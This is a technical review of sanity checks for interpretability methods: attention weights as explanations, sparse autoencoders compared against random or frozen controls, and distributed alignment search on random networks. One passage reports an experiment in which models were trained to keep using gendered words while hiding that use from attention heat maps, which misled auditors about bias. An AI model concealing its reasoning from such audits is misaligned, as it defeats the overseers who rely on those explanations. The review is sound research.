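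They also searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while changing a classifier's output by at most 0.01. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights with a JSD close to the maximum. In the film review, the original heat map highlighted "waste" and the adversarial one highlighted "was", but the classifier's score was 0.01 with both sets of weights.

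The results of one task supported using attention weights as explanations. When a model had diagnosed diabetes from a hospital record, shuffling the weights changed its output a lot. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words in the record identify these patients, so the model needs to attend to them.

### Removing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test of attention. They asked only whether the weights identify the hidden states that matter to the prediction, regardless of which words those states reflect. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. For comparison, they did the same with a randomly chosen weight.

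Their main models computed attention over the sentences of a document, usually ten or fewer, and classified reviews by rating and questions by topic. Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the predicted class for only about 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset. It usually affected the output more than removing a random sentence did, so the weights carried some information. But for 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the class. Part of the reason is that documents contain repeated information. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

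Serrano and Smith then removed hidden states one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the predicted class changed. They repeated this in random order and in order of the gradient, which measures how strongly the decision depends on each attention weight. The attention order often needed fewer removals than the random order but more than the gradient order. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did.

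The gradient has an advantage in this comparison because it is negative for a hidden state that counts against the predicted class. Attention weights are always positive, so removing hidden states in order of attention may remove evidence against the prediction first, which makes the prediction less likely to change. Serrano and Smith noted that a looser definition of importance would count influence towards any class. Still, when they trained models without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, which again suggests that the encoder's mixing of information between words is a main cause of attention's poor results.

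### The case for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the experiments with altered weights, because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and a classifier reduces them to one number, so many weightings unsurprisingly give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding an alternative does not make the original false.

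They proposed four tests of their own, using BiLSTM models and six of the classification tasks. In the first, they trained models that gave every word the same weight. The F1 scores below combine precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Learned attention | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
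| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |

Learned attention added less than 0.01 on the last three tasks. Changing the weights there is bound to have little effect, since the model does almost as well without learning them. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They dropped the two news tasks but kept SST as a borderline case, though its gain of 0.009 is almost the same as the 0.008 for hockey and baseball.

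Next, they trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, to measure how much attention varies between ordinary training runs. The weights were fairly stable on SST, but for patients without diabetes they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights looked less remarkable. This does not make the heat maps more trustworthy, because a doctor should hesitate to read much into highlighted words if another seed would have highlighted different ones.

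To find adversarial weights that a real model would produce, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole second network to match the original's predictions while moving its attention away. For each text, the loss was

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b),

where a is the adversary and b the original model. TVD is the distance between their predictions, KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets how strongly training rewards different weights.

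On all four remaining tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter found such an adversary, a network whose attention differed from the original's by an average JSD above 0.4 but whose F1 score was about the same. On IMDB, the JSD could reach 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 score of 0.905. On diabetes, a similar JSD of 0.646 lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.690. They concluded that attention is easy to manipulate on most of these tasks, though less easy than it had seemed from searching separately for each text.

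In their last test, they checked whether the weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a simple network that processes each word independently of its neighbours. They fixed its attention weights in advance in every condition except one, in which the network learned its own.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
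| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped the simple network more than uniform weights or the weights it learned itself, so they are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights did much worse on every dataset except anemia, where they were closer to the BiLSTM's.

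The simple network's results are good evidence that ordinary attention tends to pick out informative words, but weaker evidence about how the BiLSTM reached its answer. An adversary can attend to "was" and still get information about "waste" from the hidden state there, whereas the simple network would receive only the word "was". Its poor score with the adversary's weights shows that the highlighted words are uninformative by themselves, but the adversary may still have relied on their hidden states.

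An experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, also reviewed by Bibal and colleagues, shows that attention weights could mislead an audit. The team trained models on data in which gendered words such as pronouns were strong clues to the answer, and penalized attention to those words. The models kept using the words, but the heat maps no longer showed them, and users wrongly believed that the models were unbiased.

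### Altering the explanation instead of the model

Jain and Wallace reversed the weight randomization test by keeping the model, replacing the explanation and checking whether the prediction changed. The prediction may stay the same because the task doesn't need attention, because the encoder has spread the information across token positions, or because the text contains more evidence than the model needs. If ten sentences of a review call the film terrible, the model will still predict a negative rating when the weight moves from one of them to another, even if the original weights correctly recorded which sentence contributed most.

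The comparison condition therefore needs its own checks, as it did in the dispute over weight randomization. The uniform baseline shows whether the task needs attention at all, and the other random seeds show how much variation is normal. Without these checks, attention can fail a test because the task didn't depend on it.

Retraining the adversary brings a different problem, because its attention weights come from a real model but not the one being examined. Two networks might reach the same answers through different reasoning, and each network's attention could describe its own reasoning correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, trace the disagreement to assumptions about when models reason alike. Jain and Wallace's argument assumes that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. The retrained adversary counts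 against attention only if two models that make the same predictions also reason in the same way. Neither assumption can be relied on for large networks.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. They argue that any explanation simplifies the model, so a determined search will find a counterexample to every method. They would rather know how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. The evidence on attention varies by task. According to Bibal and colleagues, one study found that altering the weights did significant damage in translation and in tasks that compare two texts, but that attention was not an explanation in single-text tasks such as sentiment classification.

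*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes a version of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection in its definition of faithfulness. An explanation must predict the effects of interventions on the model, and training must have prepared the model for those interventions. Jain and Wallace's shuffled weights would not meet the second requirement. Serrano and Smith had taken a partial precaution by rescaling the remaining weights, which kept their sum the same as in training.

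### Attention as evidence in 2025 and 2026

Modern language models are transformers, which apply attention many times in every layer. Each layer mixes information from more words into the hidden states, so a weight in a late layer is at least as hard to trace to a single word as one in a BiLSTM.

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) tested a modern counterpart of the uniform baseline. They fixed the attention weights at random values that did not depend on the input and trained the rest of the transformer. This model classified the sentiment of Yelp reviews with 92.56% accuracy, compared with 90.55% for a standard transformer. But it reached only 11.24% at looking up a value in a list of up to 30 pairs, where the standard transformer reached 100%. A transformer may therefore not need learned attention to classify the sentiment of a review,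 although a heat map could plausibly explain how it finds an item in a list.

Some researchers still use attention heat maps to explain errors. *The Power of Order* (2026) reorders the rows and columns of a table until a language model answers a question about it wrongly. In one example, attention to the cell that names the correct competition fell by more than a factor of four, which the paper presents as "mechanistic insight" into the failure. A useful control would be to measure attention under a reordering that the model handles correctly. If attention to that cell falls there too, the drop doesn't explain the error.

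*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares attention in failures and successes for models told not to use a certain word. Attention to the forbidden word in the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The forbidden word received more attention than the negation whether or not the model obeyed, but a heat map of a failure alone might have suggested that the model failed because it fixated on the word.

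Other studies change attention and measure the result. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in four small language models. Attention to these tokens rose by 16–24% at a distance of five tokens, the only distance at which they verified the increase. Predictions did not improve in two of the models, gains and losses roughly cancelled out in another, and the last showed preliminary signs of harm. They concluded that attention is largely descriptive. The evidence is thin, because the null results concerned distances of 40 to 90 tokens. The models had also never trained with the added constant, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too.

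*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) avoids both problems by using artificial tasks with a known correct attention pattern and intervening during training. In one setting, a small transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased its attention towards the correct pattern, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps.

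## Sparse autoencoders on random transformers and with frozen parts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find a network's concepts without labelled examples, so researchers can't test it by shuffling labels, as they can with a probe. They have instead trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, or frozen parts of the SAE at random values. Both controls scored close to ordinary SAEs on some of the usual metrics.

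### Superposition and the autoencoder

Single neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts, or features, than it has neurons. In this account, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and the activations are the sum of the directions of the active features. Some directions must overlap, but the network can still separate the features if only a few are active at once.

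For example, a layer might have two neurons and three features, with feature A pointing along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87). Activations of (2, 0) could come from A alone at strength 2, or from A at strength 3 combined with B and C at strength 1 each. If features are rarely active, A alone is much more likely, and an SAE is designed to favor that explanation.

For an activation vector x, the SAE computes

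z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc), and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The encoder W_enc largely determines when each latent fires and how strongly. The decoder W_dec has one column per latent, which is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ.

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors and the second penalizes activity. In the example, the activity penalty is 2λ for using A alone and 5λ for using all three features. Newer designs limit the number of active latents more directly. TopK keeps the k most active latents for each input, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold below which a latent stays off.

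### Four indirect scores

Since nobody has a list of a language model's true features, researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. The simplest is explained variance,

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²,

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always returns the average activation.

To compute the auto-interpretability score, Korznikov and colleagues gave a language model up to 15 of the texts that most strongly activated a latent and asked it for a short description of the latent. A second model received the description and 100 texts, half of which activated the latent, and predicted which ones did. The score is the second model's accuracy, so guessing gives 0.5.

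Sparse probing tests whether single latents match known concepts, such as positive sentiment. The researcher finds the latent whose activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a linear probe on that latent alone. A more lenient version uses the five latents that differ most.

In causal editing, researchers change the latents and observe the effect on the model. In the RAVEL benchmark, they take a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replace some of the latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The RAVEL score averages how well the edit changes the chosen attribute and how well it preserves the others. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve the other attributes but never change the chosen one.

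### The one-layer control

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They worried that the latents might reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the transformer had learned. As a control, they shuffled the entries within each of the transformer's weight matrices, which kept the distribution of the weights, and trained another SAE on the shuffled transformer.

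Many of the control's latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others fired at seemingly arbitrary points in recognizable contexts such as computer code, and the team could not find a sensible interpretation for them. The team concluded that training had given the activations a richer structure than the text alone would have given them.

By contrast, when Anthropic's model Claude described the latents and predicted their activity from the descriptions, the random transformer had the higher median score. According to an appendix, this happened because the random transformer's latents formed two clusters. Latents in one cluster fired on only one token, even at their weakest, which makes them trivial to describe. Those in the other scored about as badly as ordinary neurons. Among latents that were not tied to a single token, the trained transformer's scored higher.

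Two other measures favoured the trained transformer. In one, Claude used each latent's description to predict which next tokens the latent would make more likely. Its median accuracy was 74% for the trained transformer and 50%, or chance, for the random one. In the other, a team member rated how interpretable each latent was without knowing where it came from. These ratings were slightly biased towards the trained transformer, because 3 of the 14 available points depended on the latent's effect on the next token, which shuffled weights make meaningless.

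As early as 2023, the measure that is easiest to apply to thousands of latents scored a random network above a trained one. The two tests that correctly ranked the trained network higher both measured a latent's effect on the model's output, which SAE training does not use.

### From one layer to 6.9 billion parameters

Heap and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

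- the trained model
- a model with new random weights throughout, matched to the mean and variance of each trained matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the model as it stood before its first training step
- the trained model, but with fresh random noise in place of a token's embedding every time the token occurs

The last version is a control for the scoring procedure. Words no longer have consistent representations in it, so no description of a latent should predict where that latent fires.

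A language model with 70 billion parameters described 100 latents from each SAE, then judged whether the marked tokens in a text were ones where the latent fired. The noise control scored near chance, as expected, while the random models scored much closer to the trained model than to the noise control. Scores rose with model size for every version except the noise control, so larger random models also looked more interpretable. Explained variance was broadly similar for trained and random models, and often far lower for the noise control.

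Another experiment suggests that the auto-interpretability score depends little on the quality of the SAE. Heap and colleagues trained a small SAE on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a dictionary twice as wide as the activations and four active latents. The standard SAE had a dictionary 64 times as wide as the activations and 32 active latents. The small SAE's reconstructions were clearly worse, but its auto-interpretability scores were about the same.

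Individual latents show how a random network can score well. One latent from an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fired on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical training equipment or Asics shoes. Another, from a fully randomized model, fired on "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark. The language model described this second latent as covering people or entities with authority over something, so someone who read only the description could conclude that the random network had a concept of authority.

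To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over the vocabulary. If pₜ is the share of the activity that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

A latent that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that fires equally on eight different tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones.

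The noise control had high entropy at every layer, so high entropy alone is not a sign of quality. Entropy is more informative when considered together with auto-interpretability. In the random versions of the largest model, latents that fired on a wider variety of tokens tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained model had a group of latents that fired on many different tokens and still had descriptions that predicted their activity. This is decent evidence that the SAEs captured something the model had learned, although Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary.

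The paper's claim became narrower between versions. Its first title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and its introduction suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The current title is about automated metrics instead, and the text now states that SAEs may well capture more from trained transformers than from random ones. The narrower claim fits the entropy results better. Korznikov and colleagues still cite the paper under its old title in a table of SAE limitations.

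### Why a random transformer has sparse features

Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why SAEs work so well on random networks. One is that the input already has sparse structure, which a random network preserves. Suppose the input is x = Dz plus a little noise, where z is a list of features that are mostly zero and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

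Wx = (WD)z + W(noise).

The features z are the same as before, and only their directions have changed. An SAE can look for them in Wx much as it could in x.

Token identity is a feature of this kind, since each position in a text contains exactly one token out of tens of thousands. A random network gives each token a fairly consistent direction, which would explain why the SAEs find so many single-token latents. It would also explain the noise control's result, since tokens there have no consistent direction for the network to preserve.

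The other explanation is that random networks create sparse structure themselves. In small experiments, the team passed artificial data through a random two-layer network and trained SAEs on the output. The output was easier to represent with a few active latents than the input, even when the input was Gaussian noise. The same was true of word embeddings. The team found some support for both explanations but did not determine which matters more in a transformer.

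### Recovering features that are known to exist

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE that reconstructs activations well has found the right features. Their artificial activations had 100 dimensions and contained 3,200 random feature directions, about 20 of them active at a time. The SAEs had the same number of latents as there were features, and the same number active at a time. A feature counted as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of some latent, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

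When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3, and JumpReLU and a fourth design, Matryoshka, did about as badly, although these three each explained roughly 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

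TopK's near-perfect result shows that the easier task was solvable. The other designs reconstructed the data fairly well using a different set of directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK leaves less room for such alternatives because it strictly limits the number of active latents for each input. The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike those of a real network, but TopK also came first on a separate benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents on that benchmark, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others.

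On real language models, frozen versions of TopK score almost as well as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues take this to mean that TopK's advantage disappears there, but their own synthetic results show that an SAE can score well without recovering the features. We therefore can't tell from the similar scores whether TopK found the features of a real model.

### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

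Instead of randomizing the transformer, one can keep the trained network and use a worse dictionary. An early blog post, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, compared learned dictionaries with random matrices on 40 to 150 features each and found that the learned dictionaries did better under autointerpretation. Korznikov and colleagues made the comparison stricter by randomizing only one part of the SAE and training the rest.

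They report scores of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for the trained SAE on auto-interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on causal editing. The baseline scores are the best results from different baselines. The table lists each baseline separately for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, with an average of 160 active latents. Each number is a mean over three training runs.

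| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Probing, best five | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept within cosine 0.8 of its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, and the editing score of 0.73 comes from the decoder that could still move. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder also used some information from the data, because its directions were drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. When the directions were drawn uniformly at random instead, its explained variance fell to 0.430 and its probing score to 0.669.

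An ineffective edit would score 0.5. The trained SAE beat that baseline by 0.22, the SAE with a frozen encoder by 0.14, and the SAE with a fully frozen decoder by 0.05. Fully freezing the decoder therefore removed about three quarters of the trained SAE's gain.

It also matters which part is frozen. Auto-interpretability and sparse probing use only when and how strongly latents fire, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a fully trained encoder, so its good results on these two scores are not very surprising. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, noting that the controls leave every unfrozen part free to learn. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for these two scores, and it did clearly worse on both. Only about 30% of its latents had an auto-interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained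 SAE averaged 0.90.

Even so, the frozen encoder's probing score is uncomfortably high. Guessing gives 0.5, so an SAE whose latents respond to random directions kept more than half of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. For almost any concept, some of the 73,728 latents will correlate with it by chance, and sparse probing selects the best one.

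The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for editing, across three sets of activations and two SAE designs. With only three runs per condition, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equal. The auto-interpretability scores come from a single run and were not tested for significance.

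On layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Meta's Llama-3-8B, the editing scores of trained and frozen SAEs all lay between 0.48 and 0.54. Shi and colleagues therefore regard layer 12 of Gemma as the informative case for editing. The trained SAEs probably had little effect at the other two sites, so the baselines had almost no effect to match. The probing results were less favourable to the baselines on layer 19 than on layer 12. On layer 19, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.806 and the better of its two frozen decoders scored 0.730.

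### How far a nearly frozen vector can turn

The baseline for the main result on editing keeps each decoder vector at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting vector. Korznikov and colleagues argue that such an SAE cannot have found real features. They calculate that, in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, an arbitrary feature direction has a probability of less than 10⁻³¹⁵ of being that close to any of the 73,728 starting vectors.

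The calculation is right, but it only rules out a nearly exact match. A decoder vector d that has turned as far as the rule permits has the form

d = 0.8u + 0.6v,

where u is its random start and v is any direction at right angles to u. In 2,304 dimensions, a random start is almost at right angles to any given feature f, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore choose v to be almost the same as f, which gives d a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature. If the SAE uses whichever of its starting vectors happens to be closest to f, the cosine can reach about 0.67.

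That cosine is below the 0.8 that counted as recovery in the synthetic experiment, but it is about thirty times the typical cosine between random directions. Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits, and the same geometry shows how much freedom each one left.

| Minimum cosine with random start | Cosine within reach of almost any feature | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Causal editing |
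|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Fully frozen | 0.02 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Editing performance hardly drops when the vectors can rotate slightly, but it drops sharply when their directions are fixed. This suggests that editing depends mostly on the small learned part of each direction. The probing score barely changes in the bottom four rows, which is expected if it depends mainly on the encoder.

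Korznikov and colleagues describe the result as support for "lazy training", in which an SAE improves its reconstructions by moving its vectors only slightly from their random initial values. They observed similar behavior in an ordinary JumpReLU SAE. After 5% of its training, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder vectors had moved little.

The table still supports Korznikov and colleagues' main conclusion about metrics. If editing works just as well with directions that have a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with the best ones, a good editing score cannot show that a latent's direction is the one the model uses. The table does not support the claim that random SAEs are as good as trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues also reject that claim and describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general.

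### Tests that separate trained from random

Other evidence indicates that the usual scores are too coarse. Shi and colleagues describe an audit in which SAEs trained on synthetic data all reached more than 99% accuracy on sparse probing, although the average cosine similarity between their latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Another common score, which measures how well an SAE can remove one concept without affecting others, was higher for a random transformer than for a trained one. That score is relative to the accuracy of probes on the same model, which start out much less accurate on a random model.

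Board games allow a stricter test because the right answer is known. A transformer trained on chess game records has to track the board to predict legal moves. In a 2024 study that Shi and colleagues review, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on such a model and checked the latents against the actual piece positions. Their coverage metric measures how well the best single latent identifies each fact about the board, such as a knight on f3. Their board reconstruction metric selects latents that indicate a fact with at least 95% precision and measures how well they can be used to rebuild the board in new games.

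| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs on the trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs on a random transformer | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained transformer | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Both gaps between the trained and the random transformer are more than twice as large as any probing or editing gap in the tables for Gemma. The SAEs clearly found information that the transformer had learned, though less than probes trained with labels did. This test also needed a control, because the SAEs scored 0.52 on board reconstruction even at the first layer, where probes found little information about the board. Most of that score came from pieces that had not yet moved, and excluding pieces on their starting squares cut it to 0.01.

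Researchers can test SAEs against a known circuit, as they can against a known board. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 Small tends to continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads that produce this behaviour. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov and colleagues (2024) tested whether changing a few latents had the same effect as replacing an activation with one from a different prompt, such as one with the names swapped. According to Shi and colleagues, SAEs with decoders frozen at their random initial values did markedly worse than trained ones.

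Shi and colleagues contrast this with RAVEL, where a constrained baseline matched the trained SAE. Much of the contrast disappears when both tests use the same baseline. Fully frozen decoders also did much worse than the trained SAE on layer 12 in RAVEL, and only the decoder whose directions could rotate matched it.

Controlling a model by editing latents does not prove that the model itself uses those latents as units, since several sets of edits may have the same effect. The chess and circuit tests also depend on knowledge that researchers lack for most of what a language model does. A practical alternative is to test the SAE on a task with known answers and compare it with a random dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE latents to match corresponding entries across collections, and replaces the encoder with a random one of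 the same width and sparsity as a control. On biomedical matching tasks, the trained SAE's mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right match always comes first, was 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random encoder's. The random encoder also did worse on these tasks than the model's original activations.

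## Causal abstraction and circuits in random networks

A probe can detect tense in a network that doesn't use it, and an attention map can highlight words that barely affect the prediction. Both methods only observe the network, so many researchers turned to interventions, which change something inside the network and measure the effect on its output. But the most popular intervention methods also have a trained part, which can account for much of their success on random networks.

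### Swapping activations

The basic intervention is activation patching. A researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations at some location. They then run it on a second input, the base, and replace the activations at that location with the recorded ones. If the output changes, the activations there affect it.

Patching can also test a hypothesis about the whole computation. A standard example is a task called hierarchical equality. The input consists of four objects, and the network must decide whether the two pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does:

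y = ((x₁ == x₂) == (x₃ == x₄)).

An obvious algorithm computes L, whether the left pair matches, and R, whether the right pair matches, and then answers "yes" if L and R are equal. A network that gives the right answers might work differently. We can test whether it uses this algorithm with the base input A, B, C, D and the source input E, E, F, F. The right answer to both is "yes", because neither pair matches in the base and both match in the source. If we replace only L in the base with its value from the source, the algorithm treats the left pair as matching and the right pair as not matching, so it answers "no". If the network stores L at some location, patching that location with its value from the source should also switch the network's answer from "yes" to "no".

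This is an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these interventions in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Guessing gives about 50% on a yes-or-no task like this one. If the outputs match under every intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, and researchers usually say that the network implements it.

### Distributed alignment search

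A network can store L without dedicating a neuron to it. Suppose L and R are each 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, and two neurons have activations a = (L + R)/2 and b = (L − R)/2.

| | a | b | L = a + b | R = a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base after swapping a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base after swapping a + b | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Swapping the first neuron changes both L and R. To change L alone, one has to swap the sum a + b and keep the difference.

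An alignment map φ converts the activations h into new variables z = φ(h). Some of these variables stand for L, some for R and some for nothing in the algorithm. The map must be reversible so that the researcher can replace the values of the variables that stand for L, convert the result back with φ⁻¹ and let the network continue. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this procedure as activation patching in a transformed basis.

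Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, finds the map by gradient descent. The network stays frozen while training adjusts φ to minimize

−Σ log p(y* | base input, intervention),

where p is the network's output probability and y* is the algorithm's answer under the same intervention. The original maps were rotations, which are linear. Geiger and colleagues found perfect alignments on hierarchical equality and on a language task about whether one word's meaning entails another's.

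DAS trains the map on the same kind of outcome that IIA later measures, so the map might learn to produce the algorithm's answers instead of locating where the network computes them. The original experiments included a check on random networks. According to the 2026 blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, IIA stayed near chance for small random networks but rose to 0.64 when the hidden layers were 256 times as wide as the input. With enough dimensions, training even a rotation can raise IIA on a random network.

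### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
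- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. The team proved that the second holds with probability one for transformers with random real-valued weights. They also tested 1.28 million inputs in a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third can fail for language models with large vocabularies, although in practice these models seem able to produce almost any token.

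The core of the proof concerns a single layer and a variable such as L:

1. There are countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers. The map can therefore give each input a different value in every coordinate of z, so that each coordinate acts as a serial number for the whole input.
2. After a swap, the coordinate for L contains the source's serial number and the others contain the base's. Together they identify both inputs, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer y*.
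3. If the two inputs differ, this mixture of serial numbers never occurs in an ordinary run, so φ⁻¹ is free to convert it into any activations that make the later layers output y*. There are uncountably many to choose from, because a slight change to suitable activations leaves the output the same. Each mixture can have its own, which keeps the map reversible.
4. Without a swap, φ⁻¹ simply undoes φ and the network runs as usual. It then has to give the right answer by itself, which is why the theorem assumes that it solves the task.

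Repeating the construction layer by layer covers algorithms with several steps. The resulting map is a lookup table for combinations of inputs. The later layers only turn the activations that the map selects into an output, so an IIA of 100% is not evidence that the network computes L.

Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. They prove that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

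### Perfect scores on random networks

The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so it doesn't apply to most random networks. Sutter and colleagues tested such networks with three kinds of map. The identity map swaps individual neurons, the linear map is an orthogonal matrix as in DAS, and the non-linear map is a RevNet, a neural network with reversible layers.

Their network for hierarchical equality had three layers of 16 units and was more than 99% accurate after training. IIA for the algorithm that computes L and R was close to perfect in every layer with a RevNet, but fell substantially in the third layer with linear maps. A researcher who used only linear maps might conclude that the network had already combined L and R by the third layer, but the RevNet result removes the evidence for that conclusion.

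They then aligned the same algorithm with the first layer of untrained networks. The most complex RevNet reached more than 80% in the best of five runs, although the networks could not do the task. Simpler maps, including linear ones, reached high scores only gradually as the network learned.

One algorithm, which stores a copy of the first object, x₁, and does all the comparisons at the end, did not fit even the trained network. IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. A RevNet trained on only 1,000 interventions scored over 99% on those same interventions, but with the usual 1.28 million it never got above 55%, even on its training data. The RevNet was probably too small to store the lookup table that the proof describes. So the claim that any algorithm fits any network holds for maps of unlimited complexity, but a map used in practice may still fail to fit a wrong algorithm.

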